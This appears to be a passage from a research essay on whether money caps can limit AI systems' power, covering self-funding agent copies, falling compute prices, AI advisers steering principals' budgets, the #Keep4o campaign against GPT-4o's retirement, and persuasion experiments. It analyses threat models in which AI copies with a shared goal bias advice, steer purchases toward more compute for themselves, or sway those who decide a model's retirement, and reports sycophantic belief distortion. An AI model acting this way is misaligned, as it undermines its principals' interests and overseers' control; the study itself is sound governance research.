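Without a common budget, the total depends on how many agents there are. One argument for expecting a very large number is that training an AI system takes far more compute than running a copy of it. On one estimate, once a developer has trained the first system that can do any job a person could do remotely from a computer, the computers used for training could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That many copies would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

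No copy would need to be smarter than a person. A population of that size could do research, earn money, and spend it on running more copies. The danger would come from their number and their ability to act together, and a cap on each copy does not restrict either.

With an allowance of $100 a day each, 300 million copies could spend $30 billion a day, which no developer is likely to provide. A cap only permits spending, so the agents together cannot spend more than their owners provide plus what they earn. The estimate of 300 million copies depends on assumptions about a system that might arrive around 2036, and the copies would count as one population only if they pursued common aims.

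In October 2026 the research institute Epoch AI reported that the current expansion of AI computing could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. Its list of findings, *Our latest work*, puts growth in the capacity to run agents at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity as a whole. If the number of agents grew 4.6-fold each year while each kept a $100 allowance, a total of $1 million a day would become $4.6 million after one year and about $21 million after two.

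A limit on running costs can restrict the number of agents. If owners may spend at most B on compute and each agent costs c to run, there can be no more than B/c agents, so

M ≤ B·k/c

With $1 million a month for compute and a running cost of $100 per agent, the maximum is 10,000 agents. Together, the compute budget and the cap on each agent's spending limit total spending, which the cap alone could not do. That limit stays fixed only while the running cost does. If the running cost halves, the budget supports twice as many agents, and the most they can spend in total doubles.

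### Agents that pay their own way

An owner who subsidises an agent will stop adding copies at some point. An agent that earns its keep does not depend on that decision. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, state the condition for this as

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week. The costs come from running the model, using outside tools, renting computers and storage, paying transaction fees, and repeating failed work.

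A spending cap on each agent can slow the growth in their number, while a cap on an agent and all its copies together can stop it. Suppose an agent earns $300 a month and costs $200 to run, and setting up another copy costs $500. If every agent's surplus goes towards new copies, the population grows by 20 per cent a month and reaches about nine times its original size in a year. A cap of $250 a month on each agent leaves only $50 for new copies, so growth falls to 10 per cent a month, or about threefold in a year. If the same $250 covers an agent and all its copies together, there can never be a second agent, because two would cost $400 a month to run. The example assumes that every copy finds as much paid work as the first, which is doubtful once there are many.

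How copies of an agent hold their money would affect which cap is practical. Qu and colleagues compare copies that each control a separate wallet with copies that share one. If the copies share a wallet, the developer can hinder all of them at once by withdrawing the funds. Qu and colleagues expect that arrangements that return some of the profit to the developer will appear before fully independent ones. If they are right, at least some of the early money will pass through an account where one limit can cover many agents.

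There is still little evidence that agents can support themselves for long. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model, MiniMax M2.5, with a reported running cost of about a dollar an hour in some configurations, or about $168 a week. An agent with that income and running cost would have about $32 left before other expenses. This comparison is rough, because the figures come from different systems and one good week is weak evidence of what an agent would earn over a year.

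Agents have done worse on more demanding work. One of the leading agents succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test built from real freelance work. Models have improved a great deal since then, but in November 2026 Epoch AI reported that none of the six models it tried on its own staff's tasks, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met its standard for employees. An agent that fails that standard could still make a profit, since some customers will pay for simpler or rougher work.

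The cost of running the model may be a smaller obstacle than the quality of the work. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that for tasks long enough that leading models complete them only half the time, running the model costs roughly 3 per cent of what a human would. If a customer pays $100 for a successful job and nothing for a failure, and each attempt costs $3, an agent that succeeds half the time earns an average of $50 per attempt. An agent that succeeds 2.5 per cent of the time earns $2.50 and loses money. The break-even rate is 3 per cent, so a small improvement in reliability could turn a loss into a profit.

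But the price would probably not stay at $100. If anybody can run the same model for $3, competitors will undercut the agent, or the customer will run the model herself. Cheaper AI therefore lowers an agent's revenue as well as its costs. Qu and colleagues point out that no comprehensive benchmark yet measures both. To find out whether agents could grow on their own earnings, researchers would need to run a trial with real customers that lasts long enough for competitors to respond.

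### What a capability is worth

An AI system with no money may still contain something very valuable. An employee who left a $1 trillion hedge fund with $100 million would have a ten-thousandth as much money as the fund. If the employee's wealth doubled every year relative to the fund's, catching up would take about 13 years. If the employee earned 10 per cent a year and the fund 5 per cent, it would take about 200 years. But money is only part of the fund's value, and an employee who knows its trading strategies might take something closer to a tenth of that value.

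An AI model is in a similar position, because its capability is a large part of what its developer sells. Suppose a model costs $1 trillion to train and a monopoly on its use is worth one to three times as much. Suppose also that a second company with the same model would halve the total profit and expect to win 10 to 50 per cent of the market. The model would then be worth between $50 billion and $750 billion to that company. On this argument, comparing bank balances can greatly understate what a capable AI system brings to a contest with its developer.

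The valuation may be much too high. Two sellers of the same product can undercut each other until the price approaches the cost of production, which would eliminate far more than half of the profit. A capability also quickly becomes less scarce. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Epoch AI found that the cost of a newly achieved level of performance falls by about 66 per cent a quarter at first and by 32 per cent a quarter after two years. After a year at the faster rate, the cost would be just over 1 per cent of its original level.

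A more basic objection is that "resources" are not a definite quantity that one side has more of. The hedge-fund comparison treats wealth as growing slowly through reinvestment and protecting its owner from poorer rivals. But a company can hold assets on paper while someone else benefits from them, and a decisive invention might require little more than an insight and ordinary laboratory equipment. Cortés and Pizarro defeated empires that had far more people and wealth than they did. If this objection is right, adding the model's value to its bank balance does not fix the comparison, because neither the balance nor the total measures what the system could do.

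A money cap applies to a capability only when somebody pays the AI system for it. An agent limited to holding $100 could not receive $50 billion, so the cap would be very effective at preventing a sale at that price. It would not reduce the capability itself or limit any use of it that involves no payment.

### How much AI work a fixed sum buys

If the price of AI work falls tenfold every year, a $100 spending cap will, after two years, allow work that would have cost $10,000 when the cap was set. Researchers disagree widely about the actual rate.

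*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports the fastest of the main estimates, a 13-fold fall each year in the cost of a given level of performance. The estimate comes from work at Epoch AI, where researchers looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, for about 30 cents a question. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question (Tabarrok, 2026, *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*). That 725-fold fall in under 18 months is much faster than the average.

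Roodman and Bye apply the 13-fold rate to the past five years, but Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that Epoch AI tracked costs only from 2023 and extrapolated the earlier years. The rate also varies by subject. Hindustan Times reports that costs fell by 39 to 43 per cent a quarter for game-based puzzles and 50 to 52 per cent for mathematics, or roughly 7- to 10-fold and 16- to 19-fold a year.

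*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. An earlier Epoch AI study had found falls of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower figure. They count every token a model uses to finish the benchmark, because models that reason at length can cost more per question even when each token is cheaper. They also leave out the earliest years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and include many more models.

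Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower fall of about 40 per cent a year (95 per cent interval: 10 to 59 per cent) between January 2025 and July 2026. He compares the list prices of tokens across the whole market and adjusts statistically for each model's capability. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, when cheap new models entered the data, and his index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. After release, the price of an individual model fell by only about 7 per cent a year.

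| What the estimate follows | Yearly fall in price | What $100 buys after two years, at today's prices |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a given benchmark score, Epoch AI data | 13-fold | $16,900 |
| Cost of running a benchmark at a given score, 2024–2025 | 5- to 10-fold | $2,500 to $10,000 |
| List price per token at a given capability, whole market | 40 per cent | about $280 |
| List price per token of the same model | 7 per cent | about $115 |

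Part of the disagreement is about what to measure, since a buyer who always moves to the cheapest adequate model gains more than the market as a whole. But this cannot be the full explanation, because the lowest token price for models of above-median capability in Zhu's data also fell by only about 37 per cent a year. Token prices also don't reflect changes in how many tokens a task requires. Zhu tried to estimate the price of a completed task and could not establish any decline, but his data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, too few to test Epoch's result.

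How much more an agent can get from a fixed budget each year depends on how freely it can switch models. An agent tied to one model gets only slightly more for its $100 each year. An agent that can choose any model good enough for the job may gain as much as the benchmark studies suggest. Neither gets cheaper access to the best systems, since Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold a year. They also find that scores on GPQA Diamond improved at about half the usual rate when cost was held constant. This evidence suggests that a fixed compute budget would slow the growth of what an agent can do but not stop it.

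Past rates of price decline may not continue, partly because competition can't reduce sellers' profit margins indefinitely. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better algorithms have reduced the price of running openly available models about 3.2-fold a year (uncertainty range 1.5 to 6.8). The rest of the decline comes from cheaper hardware, changes in pricing, and spending more on training to make models cheaper to run.

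A regulator could lower the cap as prices fall. To offset a 13-fold yearly decline, a cap of $100 would have to drop to about 59 cents after two years. This would hold constant the amount of AI work an agent could buy, but the agent could no longer buy a train ticket, whose price has not fallen. A separate limit on how much compute an agent may buy would avoid restricting its other purchases. Regulators would have to set that limit in units of computing work and lower it as better algorithms got more out of each unit.

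### Small training budgets

Falling costs also affect who can build capable models. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson argue that models with small budgets will eventually come close to the best ones. Their main result concerns money people spend on training, which neither a cap on AI systems' money nor a limit on running costs would cover.

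They compare two developers who both start with a training budget of $1,000. One budget stays the same, while the other grows 3.6-fold every year. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a brief on the paper, explains that better hardware and algorithms help both developers. If hardware doubles in power every two years and better algorithms double effective compute every eight months, the effective compute that the fixed budget buys grows fourfold each year, while the amount the growing budget buys grows about 14-fold.

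The richer developer's lead in compute therefore keeps widening, but its lead in performance does not. The paper measures performance by loss, a score for prediction errors in which lower is better. Loss falls more and more slowly as effective compute C grows. A simple version is

L = L₀ + A·C^(−α)

L₀ is the error that no amount of compute can remove, and A and α are positive constants. The richer developer's lead can never exceed the poorer one's distance from L₀, which shrinks every year. With A = 1 and α = 0.15, values chosen for illustration, the lead grows to about 0.23 after three or four years and then falls to 0.11 by the tenth year.

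If this holds, rules that cover only developers with large budgets will miss a growing number of capable models, and the number of agents will become harder to limit. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy suggests that governments may need to regulate data and algorithms as well as compute. But similar loss does not guarantee similar power, and the researchers' data on commercial models are consistent with the result but still sparse. The result also might not hold for models that learn from synthetic data rather than by imitating people.

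Competition is another exception, because a small difference in skill can decide who wins a contest such as a game. The developer with more compute might therefore keep its advantage for much longer. The same is true of defending a computer network against an attacker. As AI gets cheaper, an AI agent can buy more with $100, but the people defending against it can buy more too, and the agent's money cap doesn't stop them from spending more than $100.

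## Influence over the people AI systems work for

A money cap limits what AI systems spend, but not what the people they work for spend. An AI system can therefore have large effects by changing how those people use their own money and authority. No money or authority passes to the system, and the people it works for still sign the orders and can refuse.

Suppose a hospital group plans to spend $50 million on equipment and asks an AI adviser to compare suppliers. The adviser has no budget and cannot place orders, but if its advice moves 2 per cent of the planned spending from one supplier to another, it redirects $1 million. It would need to move only 0.002 per cent to match a purchasing agent with a $1,000 spending cap, and nobody would notice a change that small.

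The amount an adviser redirects depends on the principal's budget B, the share d of that budget by which the advice departs from what the principal would otherwise have done, and the share p of that departure that the principal accepts:

Money redirected = B·d·p

The adviser in the example could reach 2 per cent by recommending a 2 per cent change that the hospital accepts in full, or a 4 per cent change of which it accepts half. The formula does not include the adviser's own money.

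### Why an adviser can steer

A principal-agent problem arises when one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal), their goals differ, and the principal cannot fully control what the agent does. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies this idea from economics, and the law that developed around it, to AI systems. The paper is mainly about agents that act for their users, but much of its reasoning also applies to systems that only advise.

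An adviser usually knows things that the principal does not. Before hiring someone, an employer cannot be sure how competent they are, and may be unable to tell afterwards how well they did the work. This gap is larger when the principal could not have done the task herself. The hospital's managers could check a comparison of 400 suppliers only by repeating most of it, which would remove most of the benefit of delegating it. The law requires human agents to tell their principals the facts that matter. That duty is harder to apply to an AI system because, as Kolt points out, researchers do not yet know how to establish what a system "knows" or whether it reports that knowledge accurately.

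Instructions also leave gaps that the agent has to fill. Kolt's example is a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, without saying which website to use, what to sell or whom to sell it to. An instruction to find the hospital "the best value" is just as incomplete. Somebody must decide how much a quick repair service is worth compared with a lower price, and a small change in that judgement can move a large order to a different supplier. Kolt suggests that systems built to be uncertain about their principals' goals would ask for clarification more often, but each question takes up some of the time the principal hoped to save.

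The remaining difficulty is loyalty. The law forbids a human agent to profit secretly from the principal's business or to help a competitor. Kolt sees only limited, though growing, evidence that current AI agents pursue interests of their own. But they may still fail to put the user first, since most come from companies with products to sell. If an AI system advising a hospital favoured its developer's cloud service, it would give the developer power over the hospital's budget.

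Firms often keep human agents loyal by paying them a share of the results. Kolt cites the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who observe that robots do not necessarily care about money. A cap on an AI adviser's money has the same weakness as this kind of incentive, because an adviser that neither earns nor spends has no money to gain or lose.

### Telling influence from good service

The hospital might move $1 million to a new supplier because that supplier's scanners break down less often. In that case the adviser has done its job, and the hospital can do more with its budget. But the hospital's accounts would show the same $1 million move if the adviser had slanted its advice.

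One way to separate good service from influence is to ask what a well-informed principal would have chosen. Suppose a hospital would have spent $30 million with a supplier without an AI system's advice, and spends $31 million after taking it. If managers who knew all the relevant facts would have spent $30.8 million, then $800,000 of the increase is good service and $200,000 is influence. Only the $200,000 adds to the power of AI systems at the hospital's expense.

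Nobody can directly observe what a well-informed client would choose, but independent experts could reconstruct that choice for a sample of purchases. They would need their own sources, because if they relied on the adviser's summary of the market, they would probably repeat its slant. The test is also of little use when two suppliers are equally good. A well-informed hospital could pick either, so the adviser can determine the choice without harming the hospital.

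*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) uses a related standard that covers values as well as facts. By its definition, an AI system disempowers someone in a given situation to the extent that it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less faithful to their values. In one example, a person is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland, press her into ranking economic growth above conservation when she does not really rank them that way, or draft a public comment in her name that misstates her view.

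### Distortion in ordinary conversations

Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, looked for these three kinds of distortion in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. One AI model filtered out conversations that were plainly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

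The ratings mostly concern potential effects. A conversation scores highly if it could distort someone's beliefs, if the user hands moral judgements to the AI, or if the user delegates actions that depend on personal values. Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common of the three, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily.

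The rate of moderate or severe potential was about 8 per cent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and below 1 per cent in those about software development, which made up around 40 per cent of use. The rate for an adviser on purchasing may be closer to the one for software development, although users also handed over financial and career decisions.

Signs that distortion had actually occurred were rarer. Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations. In 0.018 per cent, they had acted in ways they seemed to recognise as not their own, such as sending a message the AI had written and regretting it. These figures are probably underestimates, because users who regret following advice may never return to say so.

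Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. They could not determine the cause. The conversations had shifted towards personal subjects, but the rate also rose within those subjects. Different people may also have been leaving ratings, or the people who left them may have become more willing to confide in an AI.

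Users rated the affected conversations favorably more often than average. Approval was also above average when users had come to believe something false, but well below average when they had acted against their own values and seemed to know it. Training models to win approval might therefore reward some kinds of distortion. In a test with 360 invented prompts, a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness neither strongly encouraged disempowering answers nor discouraged them.

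None of this is evidence that an AI system had a plan. Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by agreeing too readily with what they already thought, and users often came looking for agreement. When someone brings a suspicion and leaves more certain of it, the AI has changed what happens next, but in a direction the user set.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users of GPT-4o went further and pressured OpenAI on the model's behalf. GPT-4o had been the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and withdrew it from most users. Protests began within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI made GPT-4o available again as an option.

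Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 13 per cent described depending on GPT-4o for work, and about 27 per cent described an emotional attachment. One user had treated the model as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a huge blow. Another believed that their companion, Rui, could not exist on any other model. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people writing for an audience may exaggerate their grief, so these percentages are weak evidence about ChatGPT's users in general.

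Many of the protesters objected to how OpenAI had acted. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were more likely than others to mention users' rights (27.7 per cent compared with 14.9 per cent), but not clearly more likely to mention grief or friendship. Earlier campaigns against changes at Twitter and Reddit show that people will protest to keep a familiar service without any attachment to an AI system.

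OpenAI (2026) announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some paying subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth and conversational style, but that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. The campaign continued, but OpenAI retired the model on the announced date. Yiwen Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts under the hashtag between August 2025 and the end of March 2026.

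GPT-4o owned nothing and had no budget, but protests from its users led OpenAI to keep it in ChatGPT for about six more months. OpenAI paid for the compute, so a cap on the model's own money would have made no difference. OpenAI says the users' feedback also influenced the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so some of GPT-4o's manner may have carried over to those later models.

There is no evidence that GPT-4o sought any of this. *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, a 2026 paper on successive GPT models, reports one researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its retirement. That could happen without the model aiming for it, because people defend what they are fond of. Whether it counts as undue influence depends on whether the user would still have wanted to keep GPT-4o if they had fully understood how it worked. The creative professional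 might have, but someone who believed that the model loved them back might not.

The influence failed in the end because the users it reached did not control whether the model was retired. They could complain or cancel their subscriptions, but OpenAI ran the servers. An AI system that advised the executives responsible for retiring models would be much better placed to influence the decision.

### How far people follow AI advice

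In the earlier formula, p is the share of an adviser's recommendation that the principal accepts. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured something very close to p in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* They recruited 400 employees in South Korea who choose the investments in their own workplace pensions, and asked them to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products. Participants' bonuses depended on how well their portfolios performed. Each participant then saw one of two AI recommendations and could revise the allocation.

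GPT-4 Turbo gave an aggressive recommendation and GPT-4o gave a conservative one. Choi and colleagues placed every final portfolio on a scale where the conservative recommendation is 0 and the aggressive one is 1. The two groups' averages would have differed by 1 if everybody had copied their randomly assigned advice, and by about 0 if everybody had ignored it. The actual difference was about 0.37, so the final portfolios differed on average by about 37 per cent as much as the recommendations did.

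Of the 400 participants, 81 per cent changed their allocation, and 95 per cent of those moved towards the recommendation, by about half the suggested amount. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference. The advice changed how much risk people took, but it did not detectably improve their return for a given level of risk, which matters for the test of good service.

If the hospital adopted 37 per cent of any change an adviser recommended, the adviser would have to recommend changing about 5.4 per cent of the plan, or $2.7 million, to move $1 million. This is a rough guide at best, because the balance was hypothetical, the models date from spring 2024, and a purchasing department, unlike a lone saver, has colleagues and auditors.

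In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found no clear effect on what people did with money. Participants decided how to split a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a charity that fights malaria. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and others didn't discuss it with anyone.

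| Adviser | Average donation | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
| Another participant | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| None | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

The differences were small enough to be due to chance, yet participants rated the AI adviser as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human one. People can evidently admire an adviser without changing their plans, which is a reason for caution about the high approval ratings that Sharma and colleagues found.

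The experiment was too small to rule out the kind of shift in the hospital example. A two per cent shift from £97 would be about £1.94. The observed difference between the AI group and the group without advice was a fall of £4.60, but the true difference could plausibly have been anything from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a difference as small as £1.94 would take roughly 2,500 people in each group, and this experiment had about 140.

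The advice also differed between the two experiments. Choi and colleagues' participants saw a fixed portfolio that took no account of their first choice. ChatGPT-5.5 talked with each person and affirmed what they planned to do in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. An adviser that adapts to its client gives the client less of a recommendation to follow. This may explain why one experiment found a large effect and the other did not, although choosing investments and giving to charity differ in many other ways.

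Neither experiment involved managers spending an employer's money. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes a forecasting game that comes a little closer, in which online participants act as city managers and receive advice from a company's AI, a personal AI or a human expert. One part tests whether participants will make the effort to get extra advice, which matters because a second opinion could expose a slanted one. To measure influence over real budgets, researchers would need practising managers, advisers whose slant the researchers had chosen, and experts to judge what a well-informed manager would have bought.

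### Whether scattered influence adds up

AI systems may influence millions of people and still gain very little power as a group. One user might leave a conversation more determined to sue a neighbour, and another more determined to forgive one. If conversations influence people in different directions, most of the effects cancel out, and AI systems as a group have no more control over events than before.

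The total spending that AI advisers redirect depends on how often they favour the same supplier. Suppose 10,000 companies each spend $1 million a year with one of two suppliers, and each has an AI adviser that shifts 2 per cent of that budget, or $20,000, towards the supplier it favours. If each adviser favours a supplier at random, the net shift is typically about $2 million, because the net effect of random choices grows only with the square root of their number. If all the advisers favour the same supplier, it gains $200 million. Even a split of 55 to 45 per cent produces a net shift of $20 million, ten times the random figure.

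Copies of one AI model come from the same training and may share the same biases, whereas human advisers disagree partly because they have had different lives. When Maier and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5.5 directly how to divide the £97, it gave everything to the charity in all 20 attempts, which is more agreement than most groups of human advisers would show.

That unanimity disappeared in conversation. When ChatGPT-5.5 suggested an amount to a participant, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. The model's answers leaned strongly and consistently one way when it was asked on its own, but they changed readily when it talked to someone with a different plan. For now, this is good evidence that influence through friendly conversation does not push people in one consistent direction. It is weaker evidence about systems that rank suppliers or propose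 portfolios without much discussion, since they have no client's opinion to adapt to.

The pension experiment shows how AI advice could push many people in the same direction without anyone intending it. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o recommended very different portfolios from identical information about the products. If a pension provider offered one model's recommendation to all its members, its choice of model would push them all towards more risk or all towards less.

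An accidental bias in AI systems' advice has consequences, but it gives the systems little power to achieve any particular outcome. That could change if somebody chose the bias. A developer, or an attacker who gained access to the model, could alter the advice of every copy with one update. Copies that shared a goal of their own might also bias their advice in the same direction without communicating. Someone who wanted to coordinate human advisers in this way would have to recruit them one at a time, and the risk that one of them would reveal the plan would grow with each recruit.

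A shared leaning is also easier to catch if someone compares many clients. One company would hardly notice a $20,000 shift, but a regulator with the records of all 10,000 companies would see $200 million moving to one supplier. The regulator could then ask the model to rank the same offers with the suppliers' names swapped. Swapping the names would also reveal a leaning between equally good suppliers, which the well-informed-principal test cannot detect. Companies do not normally share such records, and few would want their competitors to see them.

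### What a money cap would change

AI systems can gain influence over the people they work for without handling any money. Their influence grows when more people ask them for advice, ask about larger budgets, or accept more of the advice they get. A limit on running costs would probably do little to slow this growth, since the compute for a day of advice on a $50 million plan costs very little compared with the plan itself.

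Lowering the cap would do little to reduce this kind of power. The hospital's adviser would still redirect $1 million if the cap were zero. A lower cap could even increase the role of advice. Suppose a purchasing agent's limit falls from $1,000 to $100, and it must ask a manager to approve the other $900. If the manager approves 90 per cent of what it proposes, the agent still directs $910 of spending. How well the cap protects the hospital then depends on the manager's judgement. Neither of the experiments on advice gave the AI a budget, so researchers have yet to test how a cap and human approval work together.

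Influence is also easy to convert into what money buys, since the principal does the buying. An adviser could recommend more compute for itself, or a longer contract with its developer. As the first section showed, such purchases can remove a cap's ceiling on power if they keep growing with AI systems' other means. If they never exceed some total k, a ceiling remains. In the example where money was hardest to replace, with a cap of 100, it rises from 200 to

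2·(100 + k)

With k at 100, the ceiling doubles to 400.

Any one principal can probably keep their contribution to k fairly small. Large purchases attract more scrutiny than small ones, and a hospital, for example, can require competing bids or have people with no stake in the adviser approve any spending on AI. But k is the total over all principals, so it grows with their number even if each is careful. Almost everyone could afford a second AI adviser to check the first, though it would help much less if both ran on the same model.

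## Persuading people who have given the AI no authority

People who ask an AI system for advice are already listening and have given it a part in some decision. To persuade anyone else, the system must first get their attention, and it starts without trust or a delegated task.

A person can be an AI's principal on one subject and not on another. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe is its principal for that request, but she has not asked for its views on an election. If it offers them anyway, it does so without authority from her, even though it has her attention.

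Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, follow the political scientist John Zaller in dividing persuasion into two steps. People must receive a message before they can accept it. The number of people an AI system persuades is then

People persuaded = N·e·s

The number of people an AI system persuades is N × e × s, where N is the number of people it can contact, e is the share who engage with it, and s is the share of those who change their minds. If a million people see an invitation to chat, 1 per cent respond and 5 per cent of those change their minds, the system has persuaded 500 people. A system that is extremely good at changing the minds of people who engage with it could still persuade very few if it can contact few people or if few of them engage.

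### AI systems against expert persuaders

The best evidence on the last step comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (first released in June 2026 and later revised). They ran four preregistered experiments, with plans published before data collection, that included 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people.

The first three experiments measured attitudes. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

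The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics by vote, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in attitude compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
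| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters were coached by practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The last row compares these debaters only with AI conversations from the same experiment. By that comparison, the gap was 6.0 points before coaching and narrowed afterwards, but the debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

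The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write about as little and as slowly as the debaters did (a difference of 0.0 points, 95 per cent interval −1.7 to 1.6). The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds.

The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims were more persuasive. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally associated with persuasion.

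A messaging platform that limited AI accounts to the speed and message length of human users might remove most of their advantage within each conversation, whatever their budgets. But an AI system could still hold thousands of slow conversations at once, which no human debater can do.

Larger models may widen the lead only gradually. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that in an earlier experiment with 19 models, each tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.6 points of persuasiveness. On that trend, a hundredfold increase would add about 3.2 points, although changes in how developers train models could add more.

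### Turning persuasion into donations

The fourth experiment measured how well persuasion raised money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, some talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve. Others talked to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. A control group chatted about something unrelated.

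The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group's (95 per cent interval 16.6 to 26.0), and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6). More people gave after talking to the AI than after talking to a canvasser, and they gave larger amounts.

At these rates, AI would raise about £213,000 from a million conversations, and canvassers would raise about £66,000. These donations would not count toward a cap on the AI's own money.

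An AI system might raise more or less than these totals outside the experiment. The participants were giving away a small windfall, and people may be more careful with their wages. The money also went to a well-known charity, and an AI system that asked strangers to pay for its servers might raise much less. But the £1 limit may have held donations down, since AppcoUK's past donors to Save the Children gave an average of about £36.50.

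The researchers also paid participants about £12 an hour, so a typical ten-minute conversation cost £2, more than nine times what the AI raised from it. An AI system that bought conversations at that price and spent all the proceeds on more of them would soon run out of money. If it could win gifts of £36.50, one extra donor in every 18 conversations would cover the cost, but an experiment with a £1 bonus gives little idea of whether it could win gifts that large.

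### How long the effects last

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who rated their attitudes again, five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it participants donated.

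The charity still kept the original donations. When persuasion leads to a payment, a vote or a signature, the result can last longer than the change of mind. So someone seeking power through persuasion would care most about what people did in the first days or weeks afterwards.

A large change in someone's attitude does not guarantee that they will act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports no evidence that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour are correlated. It also suggests that studies of attitudes can miss AI's ability to mobilise people who already agree but have not yet acted.

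Repeated conversations might preserve a shift in attitude that would fade after one. Suppose a person talks to the AI every month, and the first conversation shifts their attitude by 12.9 points. Left alone, this shift would fade by the same proportion each month, reaching 1.9 points after ten months. If every later conversation has the full effect of the first, the total shift builds up to about 74 points, which is hardly possible on a 100-point scale. If later conversations only restore what has faded, the total never exceeds 12.9 points. The true figure is probably between these two, but measuring it would require an experiment that lasted months.

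### What election campaigns achieve

Political campaigns have long tried to persuade large numbers of strangers. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. Its best estimate is that campaign contact and advertising have zero effect on which candidate Americans choose in a general election.

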